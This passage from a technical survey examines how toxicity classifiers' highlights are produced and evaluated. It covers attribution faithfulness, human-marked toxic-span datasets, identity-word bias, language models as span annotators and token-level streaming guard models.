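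| BERT trained on human marks | attention | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on human marks | LIME | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Training the BiRNN on human marks raised the AUPRC of its attention weights from 0.643 to 0.841, the best result in the study. Comprehensiveness rose by only 0.003, and sufficiency got worse. The highlighted words matched people's choices much more closely, but the model's score depended on them about as much as before. Mathew and colleagues also found that giving the human marks more weight in training improved plausibility and reduced comprehensiveness.

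The most accurate classifier, BERT trained on human marks, had the highest comprehensiveness with LIME highlights but the worst sufficiency with attention highlights. Readers therefore cannot use a classifier's accuracy to decide whether to trust its highlights. The negative sufficiency in the first row means the classifier was more confident when given only the five words than when given the whole post, perhaps because the other words diluted the evidence.

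Comparing classifiers in this table requires caution because the probability a classifier gives its chosen label limits how far that probability can fall when words are deleted. A classifier that starts at 0.95 can lose much more than one that starts at 0.60, so BERT's higher comprehensiveness may partly reflect greater confidence. The table also has no random baseline to show how much deleting five random words would have lowered the scores.

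Some HateXplain labels may be wrong. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 labels in a HateXplain test set. Two specialists reviewed those posts and judged 335 of them problematic, which is 17% of the test set. They did not review the posts where the classifier and label agreed, so the overall error rate could be higher. Wrong labels distort the accuracy column but do not directly affect the deletion tests, which use the label the classifier chose.

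Muscato and colleagues reimplemented two later methods of training BERT on HateXplain's human marks. They represented the marks in several ways, such as a majority vote, every word that any annotator marked, or a graded score for each word. They report nine configurations for this dataset, all using attention for the highlights. The highest AUPRC was 0.798, compared with 0.626 for the attention weights of the 2020 BERT trained on human marks. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.260 to 0.479, below the 0.500 that LIME achieved in 2020. The configuration that agreed best with the human marks had the best ordinary sufficiency but the lowest soft comprehensiveness of the nine, at 0.386. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences may be noise. Even so, later work on this dataset has made the attention weights of BERT trained on human marks much more plausible without a matching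 gain in comprehensiveness.

### Different methods, different highlights

Schouten and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one BERT toxicity classifier and got four quite different sets of highlights. They compared the highlighted text with HateXplain's human marks, using only posts already known to be toxic. Integrated gradients had an F1 of 54.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, had 44.1, and LIME had 40.6. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline, had 27.3. DeepLIFT found 70% of the marked text, compared with 57% for integrated gradients. But only 23% of what DeepLIFT highlighted was marked, compared with 70% for integrated gradients.

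All the attribution methods were tested on the same classifier and posts, so the differences in F1 come from the methods and the thresholds tuned for each. F1 here measures plausibility, so it does not show that integrated gradients was the most faithful method. The classifier may have relied on words that annotators left unmarked.

Practitioners meet the same problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools, and 21 of them said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most judged disagreement by whether two methods had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One of the measures that the researchers derived from these interviews is

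feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

All but one of the interviewees said that the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods. By their standards, leave-one-out and Shapley values agree perfectly on "stupid idiot", because both give the two words positive scores and rank "idiot" higher. But an overlay uses colour to show the sizes of the scores, so the two methods would colour the text very differently.

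The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Deletion tests offer a better basis for choosing if the person running the overlay can query the classifier.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) gave two arguments against treating attention weights as a measure of importance. Across several language tasks, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. If a classifier gives the same toxicity score whether "idiot" gets most of the attention or almost none, the weight on "idiot" does not seem to explain the score.

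Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting mainly to the second argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network as it was. In a real network, the attention weights depend on learned parameters that also affect other parts of the calculation, so hand-chosen weights may be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead looked for alternative weights by training whole models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted the argument from correlations but concluded that earlier work "does not disprove the usefulness of the attention mechanism for interpretability".

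Jain and Wallace required an explanation to be the only one compatible with the prediction, while their critics allowed that a prediction may have several valid explanations. An overlay has to meet a more specific standard: the strongly coloured words must have affected the score more than the others did. Deletion tests address this directly.

DeYoung and colleagues' results vary by task. On a fact-checking dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely better than random scores at 0.034 and far below LIME at 0.212. On film reviews, attention had 0.129, against 0.058 for random scores and 0.187 for LIME. However, attention matched the human marks in those reviews better than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano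 and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and counted how many it took to change the verdict. In that experiment, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone.

HateXplain compared LIME with attention. LIME had better sufficiency for every classifier that allowed both methods, and better comprehensiveness for all of them except the ordinary BERT, where attention scored 0.447 and LIME scored 0.436. Attention can therefore do as well as LIME on a particular hate-speech classifier, but a developer has to test that classifier to find out whether it does.

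### Randomisation checks

In a randomisation check, a developer destroys something the highlights should depend on and sees whether they change. For example, the developer can replace a toxicity classifier's learned weights with random numbers, which erases everything it learned about toxicity, and recompute the overlay. If "idiot" is still the reddest word, the colour reflects a property of the text or of the method, such as the word's position at the end of the sentence.

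*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a related design. It trains models on a task in which neither particular words nor particular positions indicate the right answer, then examines which words and positions the attribution methods favour. A consistent preference for the first word, for instance, cannot come from the task, so it points to the method or the model's architecture. The paper also cross-checks the results with deletion tests but expects them to work poorly in this setting. When a model does not depend on any specific word, removing one changes little, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

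### What attribution scores cannot reveal

An attribution method that works as designed may still not answer the reader's question. We can compare classifier A, from the "stupid idiot" example, with a second invented classifier, B.

| Text | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "stupid" | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| "idiot" | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| "stupid idiot" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both classifiers give "stupid" a Shapley value of 0.44 and "idiot" 0.46, so their overlays are identical. If the writer deletes "stupid", A's score drops to 0.92 and B's to 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, B would accept the edited comment and A would still reject it, a difference the overlays don't show.

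Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. A user sees the attribution score of one feature and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model's output changes when that feature moves a little, for instance whether it rises or falls. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when it is true, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem states that

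specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution score can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when features contribute separately to the output, each gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function farther from the input to give the attribution score any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have the same score.

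This construction assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, which is true of moderately large neural networks but not of linear models. The guarantee fails for the worst case among these models, so the theorem alone does not show that SHAP misleads people about a typical trained classifier.

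Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They then used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on both tasks. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did better on tables but not on images.

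None of the experiments used text, and the theorem only partly applies to it. The proof does not cover Shapley values computed over whole words, because each word has only two values, present or absent. Integrated gradients operates on continuous embeddings, but a writer cannot make a tiny shift in an embedding. Still, classifiers A and B show that the same ambiguity arises with words. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, to learn what the score would be without "stupid", a user can delete the word and rerun the classifier.

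*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed. This supports scoring "smarter furniture" as one phrase instead of dividing the insult between two harmless words.

### How highlighting exposed a bias against identity words

Despite these limits, attribution has helped to diagnose a serious fault in toxicity classifiers. An early classifier from Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic.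 If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier could reduce its training error by treating the word as evidence of toxicity.

The researchers left the toxic comments unchanged and corrected the data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words in harmless contexts. This brought the share of toxic examples for each word into line with the rest of the data. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

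To measure the effect, they inserted identity words into templates such as "I am ⟨identity⟩" and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩", producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up the gaps between each word's false-positive rate and the overall rate. With the added passages, the total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while in the control it rose to 77.72. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The added passages therefore reduced the bias, but the remaining gaps were large.

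Dixon and colleagues wrote a list of 51 identity words by hand, without using attribution, and left the automatic discovery of such words to future work. Attribution can point to words that nobody had thought to test. Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab and averaged each word's attribution score over a test set, using the method that varies the words around a phrase. The 20 words with the highest averages included "muslim", "islam", "jews", "mexican" and "homosexuality". These words name groups and religions and are not insults, so the ranking exposed a fault that no single accuracy figure would have located.

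The researchers then built the attribution scores into training. They added a penalty to the usual loss L′:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the identity words w in a text, φ(w) is a word's attribution score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier could still use an identity word in combination with its context, but it paid a price for treating the word alone as evidence of hate.

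They tested the result on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained identity words and that they assumed were free of hate speech, apart from quotations. The original BERT wrongly flagged about 22% of the articles. With a strong penalty it flagged about 10%, and its F1 on the Gab posts fell only from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the identity words from all texts also reduced false alarms to about 10%, but F1 fell to 63.4 because the classifier missed more hate speech.

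The *New York Times* test matters because lower attribution scores alone could not show that the correction worked. The penalty pushed those scores directly towards zero, so they would have fallen even if the classifier had found another way to use the same words. The new ranking was mixed. "Muslim" dropped by 1,855 places, and "poisoned" and "rotting" rose, as one would hope, but "stayed" rose by 5,606 places into the top 20.

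Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, show how such a correction changes the highlights. They computed SHAP scores for "gay" in the same Wikipedia comments under two published toxicity classifiers, an original and a debiased version. The word pushed the score towards "toxic" more often in the original, and its SHAP scores were closer to zero in the debiased version. Because the comments were the same, the difference in colour could only come from the classifiers. A red "gay" in "I am a gay man" is therefore evidence about what the classifier learned and not about the sentence. The same applies to a red "idiot" in a real insult. The colour shows that the classifier reacted to the word, and a person still has to judge whether the word is offensive there.

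### Recent tests of attribution for finding bias

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this use of attribution on a larger scale, with 16 variants of common methods and classifiers that included BERT and the newer language models Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. In comments that mention a social group, they replaced the group's name with another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the classifier's probability changed. The replacement leaves a natural sentence, so the test largely avoids the objection to deleting words. They then checked whether the attribution score of the group's name predicted the size of the change.

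The best methods reliably highlighted words that drove the score. Qwen3-4B judged 4,000 comments that mentioned race, and the researchers ranked its verdicts by the size of a gradient score for the racial group's name. Replacing the name changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking the model whether its verdicts relied on bias worked much worse. It flagged only 86 verdicts, and replacing the name shifted these less than the ones it did not flag.

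Leaving out one word at a time (leave-one-out) worked best for BERT, and methods based on the size of the gradient worked best for Qwen3-4B. A method's faithfulness did not determine how well it found biased verdicts, so a developer cannot choose a method for finding them from deletion tests alone. Leave-one-out still detected the remaining bias in classifiers trained with penalties like Kennedy and colleagues', but attention weights became much less informative.

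Attribution was less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of replacing group names in a validation set and measuring how the scores changed. That approach also often took less computation. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query the model directly once the question is clear. Attribution is more useful earlier, when a developer does not yet know which words to replace.

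Wang and colleagues left out models that write a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. They found that such verdicts depended mostly on the intermediate reasoning and not directly on the words of the comment. For a guard model that works this way, highlighting only the text it judges would omit much of what determined the score.

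## Words that people mark as toxic

Attribution scores explain a classifier's output, so an overlay built from them repeats the classifier's mistakes. Another approach is to have annotators highlight the words that make a post toxic, then train a model called a span tagger to predict their highlights in new text. The tagger's score for a token estimates how likely people are to mark that token. These scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so both words of "stupid idiot" can score 0.95. A tagger's scores depend heavily on the question its annotators answered.

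### What the annotators were asked to do

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition to find toxic spans automatically. The organisers took reader comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform for news sites. At least three raters had already judged each comment, and most of them had called it toxic. New raters, up to seven per comment, then highlighted "what parts of the comments are responsible for this", in stretches of any length. Raters who thought that a comment was not toxic, or that all of it should be highlighted, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. A character counts as toxic in the final data if a majority of the raters highlighted it, which means at least four when there were seven. The final dataset has 10,629 comments, and most of the toxic spans are single words such as "stupid" and "idiot".

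For HateXplain, three crowd workers labelled each post, and Mathew and colleagues kept the majority label. If that label was hate speech or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify it. The researchers average these highlights instead of taking a majority, which preserves some of the disagreement. Posts labelled normal have no highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports derogatory language about identity groups in some of those posts, and a tagger trained on the data learns not to highlight such words.

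The two questions lead annotators to mark different words. To justify the label "hate speech", an annotator may need to highlight the name of the group under attack. "White" is among the three content words that annotators highlighted most often in offensive posts. A tagger that learns from these marks may highlight a group's name even though the name is not an insult.

Both datasets are also skewed towards explicit language. Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching for words from lists of hateful terms, and three slurs alone appear in 30% of the hateful posts. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists similar datasets in Vietnamese, Persian and Brazilian Portuguese, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds Hindi and Telugu, along with new marks for English.

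### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement between annotators is misleading because most of a post is unmarked. In the SemEval data, toxic spans cover about 13% of an average comment. Two raters who each highlighted a random 13% of the characters would still agree on 77% of them (0.13² + 0.87²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.61 on 35 comments, and always more than 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. If both raters mark 13% of the text, a kappa of 0.61 means that each leaves unmarked about a third of what the other highlights.

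Later projects mostly use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two raters and missing marks. For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had students mark posts from five older datasets, including SemEval and HateXplain. For *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) used comments from programmers reviewing each other's code. Muscato and colleagues give figures for HateXplain and for HateBRXplain, a Brazilian dataset.

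| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Agreement on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts | 2 or 3 crowd workers | α = 0.49 |
| TRuST | mixed, partly machine-written | students, from a pool of 3 | α = 0.55 |
| SemEval | news comments | 2 to 7 crowd workers | κ = 0.55 to 0.61 |
| HateBRXplain | Instagram comments on politicians | 2 experts | α = 0.62 |
| ToxiSpanSE | code review comments | 2, with a shared rubric | α = 0.81 |

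The projects calculate agreement in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Agreement on code reviews is probably high because of both the rubric and the narrow subject, where annotators typically mark words like "sucked" and "crap". Even there, the two annotators disagreed at least partly on 928 of 3,757 comments and had to settle them by discussion. Choosing the words is not always harder than judging the whole post. HateXplain's annotators agreed slightly less on the labels (0.42) than on the words, while the Brazilian experts agreed more on the labels (0.75).

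Some annotations are plainly wrong. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) describes a comment that calls people "liars" and "thugs", but in which the only text officially marked as toxic is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing".

### Toxic posts with no marked word

About 6% of SemEval's training comments and 20% of its test comments have no toxic span, although earlier raters had called all of them toxic. The new raters may have thought the comment harmless, thought all of it toxic, or highlighted different words so that none got a majority. For example, "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no toxic span, perhaps because the raters disagreed about which words to mark. The data doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tagger trained on it learns to highlight nothing both in harmless comments and in comments that are toxic from beginning to end.

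Atil and colleagues let their annotators mark a whole sentence instead of individual words. The annotators did so in 33% of the texts with any marks, which suggests that toxicity often has no obvious location within the sentence.

### Scoring a set of marks

The competition compared each system's marks with the human marks character by character. Precision, P, is the share of the system's marked characters that people also marked. Recall, R, is the share of the people's marked characters that the system found. The score for a comment is

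F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the final result is the average over all comments, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose people marked "stupid idiot" in "You are a stupid idiot". That is 12 characters, including the space. A system that marks only "idiot" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/12, so its F1 is 0.59. Marking only "stupid" gives 0.67 because the word is one letter longer. Marking "a stupid idiot" gives 0.92, so including the unnecessary "a" lowers the score far less than missing an insult does.

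If people marked nothing in a comment, a system scores 1 on it for also marking nothing and 0 for marking even one character. A system that marked nothing in any test comment would therefore score about 20 out of 100, more than the official random baseline, and one that marked something in every comment could not exceed about 80.

### Trained taggers and the 2021 results

A typical tagger is a language model such as BERT with a small classifier on top that turns the final vector at each token into a probability that the token is toxic. Many competitors used three labels, for the beginning of a toxic span, the inside of a span and everything else. Another design predicts where a span starts and ends, then keeps the start-end pairs with the highest combined scores. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs on the same underlying model in *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*.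 Labelling each token scored 68.6, and predicting starts and ends scored 65.6. Labelling each token also suits an overlay better, because every token gets its own probability.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random marking, character by character | 12.2 |
| Random marking, word by word | 17 |
| Ready-made list of 1,616 hate words | 33.2 |
| SHAP scores from a BERT toxicity classifier, above a threshold | 59.9 |
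| Word list built from the training marks | 65.0 |
| Median competitor | 67.6 |
| Winning system | 70.8 |

The winning system scored 70.83%. It used a majority vote among two models that label each token and one that predicts where a toxic span starts and ends. It beat the better word list by less than six points. That list contained words that often appeared inside the spans marked in the training data and rarely outside them, so knowing which words these raters usually mark was enough for most of the score. The word-by-word baseline and the result for the ready-made list come from Salemi and colleagues, and the other figures come from the competition report.

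Longer spans were harder to recover than single words. An attention-based system by Salemi and colleagues completely recovered 78% of single-word spans but only 16% of longer ones. Pavlopoulos and colleagues explain that short spans are mostly common swear words and insults, while the toxicity of longer ones depends more on context.

### What happens on new data

Schouten and colleagues trained systems on one of the two datasets and tested them on the other. The table shows F1 on toxic posts only, with a ready-made list of abusive words for comparison.

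| Method | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list built from training marks | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Ready-made word list | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

When tested on the other dataset, the taggers kept about 50% of their original scores on average, the four attribution methods 62%, and the lists built from training marks 34%. The ready-made list, which needed no training, beat the taggers in both directions. Taggers newer than BERT may transfer better, and two datasets are a small sample. Part of the drop may come from differences in the annotators' instructions rather than in the language. A tagger that has learned from HateXplain to mark words that justify a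 label will lose points on comments where raters marked only the insults.

The methods made different mistakes. In the errors sampled from the SemEval comments, the tagger missed an explicitly toxic word in 32% of cases, while the word list did so in 2%. The list often marked toxic words inside harmless ones, such as "lame" in "blame". The researchers also doubted the human marks in 41% of the sampled errors from HateXplain and 24% of those from SemEval, so the scores understate how often a system made a reasonable choice.

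The BERT tagger that scored 74.9 left only 12% of HateXplain's non-toxic posts unmarked. When a whole-text classifier first decided which posts were toxic, 82% of the non-toxic posts were left unmarked, but the score on toxic posts fell to 59.5 because the classifier missed some of them. An overlay that runs a tagger on every response without such a check is likely to colour words in many non-toxic responses.

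### Two definitions of a toxic span

The SemEval and HateXplain annotations mark the words that readers find offensive or hold responsible for a text's toxicity. A toxic span can also be defined as the smallest part of a text whose removal or replacement makes the text acceptable. The two definitions agree for "You are a stupid idiot", since both insults must be removed or replaced. They differ when no obvious word makes the text toxic, as three invented examples show.

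In the sarcastic remark "Well done, genius, it only took you six tries to spell your own name", many readers would mark "genius" because it is aimed at the person. But deleting it leaves the mockery intact. Replacing "your own name" with "Llanfairpwllgwyngyll" turns the remark into praise, or at worst friendly teasing, even with "genius" still there. The removal definition therefore marks the harmless words "your own name" and not "genius".

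"Women are wonderful colleagues, though they are naturally less suited to engineering" states a stereotype politely, so readers who object to it have no offensive word to highlight. Under SemEval's instructions, they could tick a box for the whole comment and highlight nothing, while TRuST's annotators could mark the whole sentence. Under the removal definition, annotators would mark only "less", because deleting it removes the stereotype. This tells an editor exactly what to cut, but a reader who saw only "less" in red would struggle to see why.

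The third sentence is "I know which bus your daughter takes home." A neighbour might write it when offering to meet the child, but after the message "Drop the lawsuit", it is a threat. Annotators who see only the sentence may mark nothing, and those who see both messages would probably mark all of it. Under the removal definition, the answer depends on which text the editor may change. If the editor can change only this sentence, all of it has to go, because changing "your daughter takes" to "you take" just threatens someone else. If the editor can also change the earlier message, deleting the demand about the lawsuit may be enough.

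The smallest part that makes a given text toxic may not be unique. For "I have met smarter furniture", an overlay based on removing words has to highlight either "smarter" or "furniture" arbitrarily, or highlight both.

### When a language model wrote the text

A model's response continues a prompt, which may itself contain toxic words. Son, Eom and colleagues (2024), in *LASER-EDIT*, present a method that finds the toxic parts of a continuation and rewrites only those. In the paper's 2026 version, they ask language models for the smallest spans whose change or deletion would make the continuation non-toxic, and tell them to ignore any toxicity in the prompt. If a user writes "My boss is a complete" and the model adds "idiot", only "idiot" counts. If the user has already written the insult and the model replies "Exactly, and everyone knows it", the reply is toxic only because of what it endorses,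 so the definition has to mark words that would be harmless elsewhere.

To test such systems, the researchers had students mark toxic words in 115 continuations by GPT-2 Large, averaging about 23 tokens. They included only texts that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or higher, which excluded polite stereotypes that Perspective missed. Two or three students marked each text, and a word counted as toxic if at least half of them chose it, so one mark was enough when there were two annotators.

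The students were told to mark the fewest words that they intuitively judged toxic, to skip ambiguous cases and not to think about later editing, so they did not apply the removal definition. Language models taking the test must apply that definition, but they are graded against the students' marks. This matters little for plain insults, but a model that correctly applied the removal definition to a sarcastic sentence could lose points. The texts are also short and mostly crude, unlike the long answers of current assistants, for which some researchers use automatic word labels instead.

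### Language models as annotators

A language model can list toxic spans from written instructions, without training on human annotations. The operator can change the definition of toxicity by rewriting the prompt. The reply is normally a list of excerpts without scores, so an overlay built from it highlights every span in the same shade. Son and colleagues ask for exact excerpts in order of appearance, with repeated words listed separately. If a response uses "idiot" once as an insult and once in a quotation, a single "idiot" in the list does not show which one to highlight.

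Atil and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models) on judging toxicity, naming the target group and extracting toxic spans. They report that smaller models trained on the human marks and labels consistently did better than prompting, and that reasoning did not help significantly. The difference was small for judging whole texts, where the best trained model had an F1 of 0.79 and the four language models scored 0.76 to 0.78.

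Son and colleagues tested newer language models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, run without reasoning to save money. Their own detector is a network of 110 million parameters that predicts the share of raters who would call a text toxic. It is an attribution method: it marks the words to which this prediction is most sensitive, and was not trained on marked words. They found it about as good as the language models at finding toxic spans, and much faster. It found 75.3% of the words that the students had marked, against 75.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But only 49% of the words it marked were correct, compared with 56% for Qwen. These figures may slightly overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers chose its sensitivity measure on the same 115 texts.

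When highlighting is used for editing, missed words matter more than false marks, because an editor can leave a wrongly marked word unchanged but cannot repair a word that nobody pointed out. False marks matter more in an overlay than in editing, because readers see harmless words labeled as toxic.

One of their examples also shows how removing toxic words can damage a text. GPT-3.5 had described the Darwin Awards, a joke prize for people who die through their own foolishness, using the words "stupid" and "sheer idiocy". Perspective scored the text at 0.62. Replacing the marked words lowered the score to 0.16, but it also changed the meaning, because the edited text said the winners died through acts of "selflessness".

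## Scoring a response as it is generated

Chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A moderation system that waits for the complete text either delays the answer or lets the user read harmful content before the check finishes. A guard model avoids both problems by scoring the prompt together with the response so far after each new token. An overlay can then colour the newest token by that score.

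*FreoStream* (2026) defines such a guard as a function

(rₜ, aₜ) = f(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, yₜ),

where x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the response and yₜ is the newest one. The output rₜ is a verdict of safe or unsafe, and aₜ is the decision to continue or block. Most guards compute a number before they turn it into a verdict, and that number is the running score.

The score at each token measures the toxicity of the whole prefix ending there, rather than of that token alone. If a response insults the user and then mentions the weather, the word "weather" can get a high score because the insult is still in the prefix, even though deleting "weather" would not make the response less toxic.

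Attribution scores for early words change as later words arrive, but running scores stay fixed because they don't take later tokens as input. If "You are an idiot" continues "is a cruel thing to say to a child", the running score at "idiot" stays high, and only later scores can fall.

Scoring each prefix of a response takes little computation if the guard is built on a model such as Llama or Qwen. These models produce a vector at each token, called a hidden state, that depends only on the tokens up to that point. A small extra layer can turn each hidden state into a score, so the guard needs only one further step for each new token. A guard built on BERT has to process each prefix from the beginning, because BERT lets every position draw on later positions.

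### Why whole-text classifiers struggle with prefixes

The simplest running score comes from an ordinary classifier, trained on complete responses and then run on every prefix. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with several models, including a 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. It passed 93% of benign responses when run on the complete text but only 63% when run on every prefix, even though the researchers counted a response as harmful only after ten tokens had scored above 0.9.

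The problem arises partly because the classifier was trained only on finished text, and partly because every prefix gives it another chance to make a mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign prefix in a thousand would flag 39% of benign 500-token responses at least once if its errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring prefixes tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower, but longer responses still carry a higher risk of a false alarm.

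Training a guard on prefixes requires a label for each prefix, but most datasets label only the complete response. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that a label for the whole response does not specify when harmful content begins. Researchers have therefore invented several ways to label individual tokens, and the resulting score means something different with each.

### Labelling the content words of harmful sentences

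Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from labels on individual words. For these labels, they created FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. They started with 43,628 responses labelled harmful or benign and had a language model label each sentence. They kept harmful responses that had at least one harmful sentence, and benign responses that had none. In each harmful sentence, they then labelled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and all other words as harmless.

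If a guide to stealing a car includes the sentence "Remove the plastic cover under the steering wheel", the words "remove", "plastic", "cover", "steering" and "wheel" are labeled harmful, and "the" and "under" are labeled harmless. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful responses are labeled harmful.

These labels train the monitor to estimate at "remove", from the prompt and the prefix, whether the sentence will turn out to be harmful, but to give "the" a low score regardless of context. An overlay of its scores would therefore tend to leave small words unhighlighted in the middle of harmful instructions, although the prefix is no safer there.

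The researchers had tried two other labelling methods. In one, they ran each harmful response through two versions of the same language model, one with safety training and one without, and labelled a token as harmful if its probabilities under the two versions differed by 0.5 or more. In the other, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and labelled the deleted words as harmful. This is close to the removal definition of a toxic span. In the example they gave the model, "Financial gain, such as insurance fraud or property theft" becomes "Financial gain, such as insurance or property."

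After inspecting the results by hand, the researchers judged neither method reliable enough. They also trained a 1.5B monitor on each set of labels and measured how well it classified whole responses, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. The monitor scored 89.9 with the labels from the two model versions, 92.8 with the deletion labels and 97.9 with the content-word labels.

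The content-word labels may have performed best in that comparison because they suit the monitor's counting rule, which doesn't establish that they are the most accurate. The monitor flags a response as harmful when enough of its tokens score above a threshold. Content-word labels mark most of the content in a harmful sentence, which provides many tokens to count, while deletion labels may mark only one or two.

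#### The three-part loss

The monitor has a token scorer, which gives each token a score cₜ, and a holistic scorer, which gives the complete response a score c_hol based on the hidden state at its last token. Training minimises

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic.

L_tok is the cross-entropy between the token scores and the word labels, and L_hol is the cross-entropy between c_hol and the label of the whole response. The weights α and β set the balance. The third part ties the two scorers together:

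L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × max cₜ).

The expression in brackets is a soft version of the rule "if the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens is harmful". If c_hol is 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the expression equals 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the expression rises to 0.955 and the loss falls to 0.05. The rule works in only one direction. If c_hol is 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.01, so it is L_tok that discourages false alarms in benign responses.

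The researchers discard the holistic scorer after training, because it needs the last token of a response, which isn't available while the response is still being generated. They use it in training so that the hidden states carry some information about how a response is likely to end. Removing L_logic lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 for the 1.5B monitor, but only from 97.5 to 96.1 for the 7B monitor.

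#### Results on whole responses

| Size | Classifier on complete responses | Same classifier on every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The figures are macro F1 on FineHarm's test set. Training on word labels recovered nearly all the accuracy that the ordinary classifiers lost on prefixes. The monitor's lead over the 7B classifier on complete responses is less convincing, because the 7B model scored lower than a classifier one-fifth its size, which suggests it was trained poorly.

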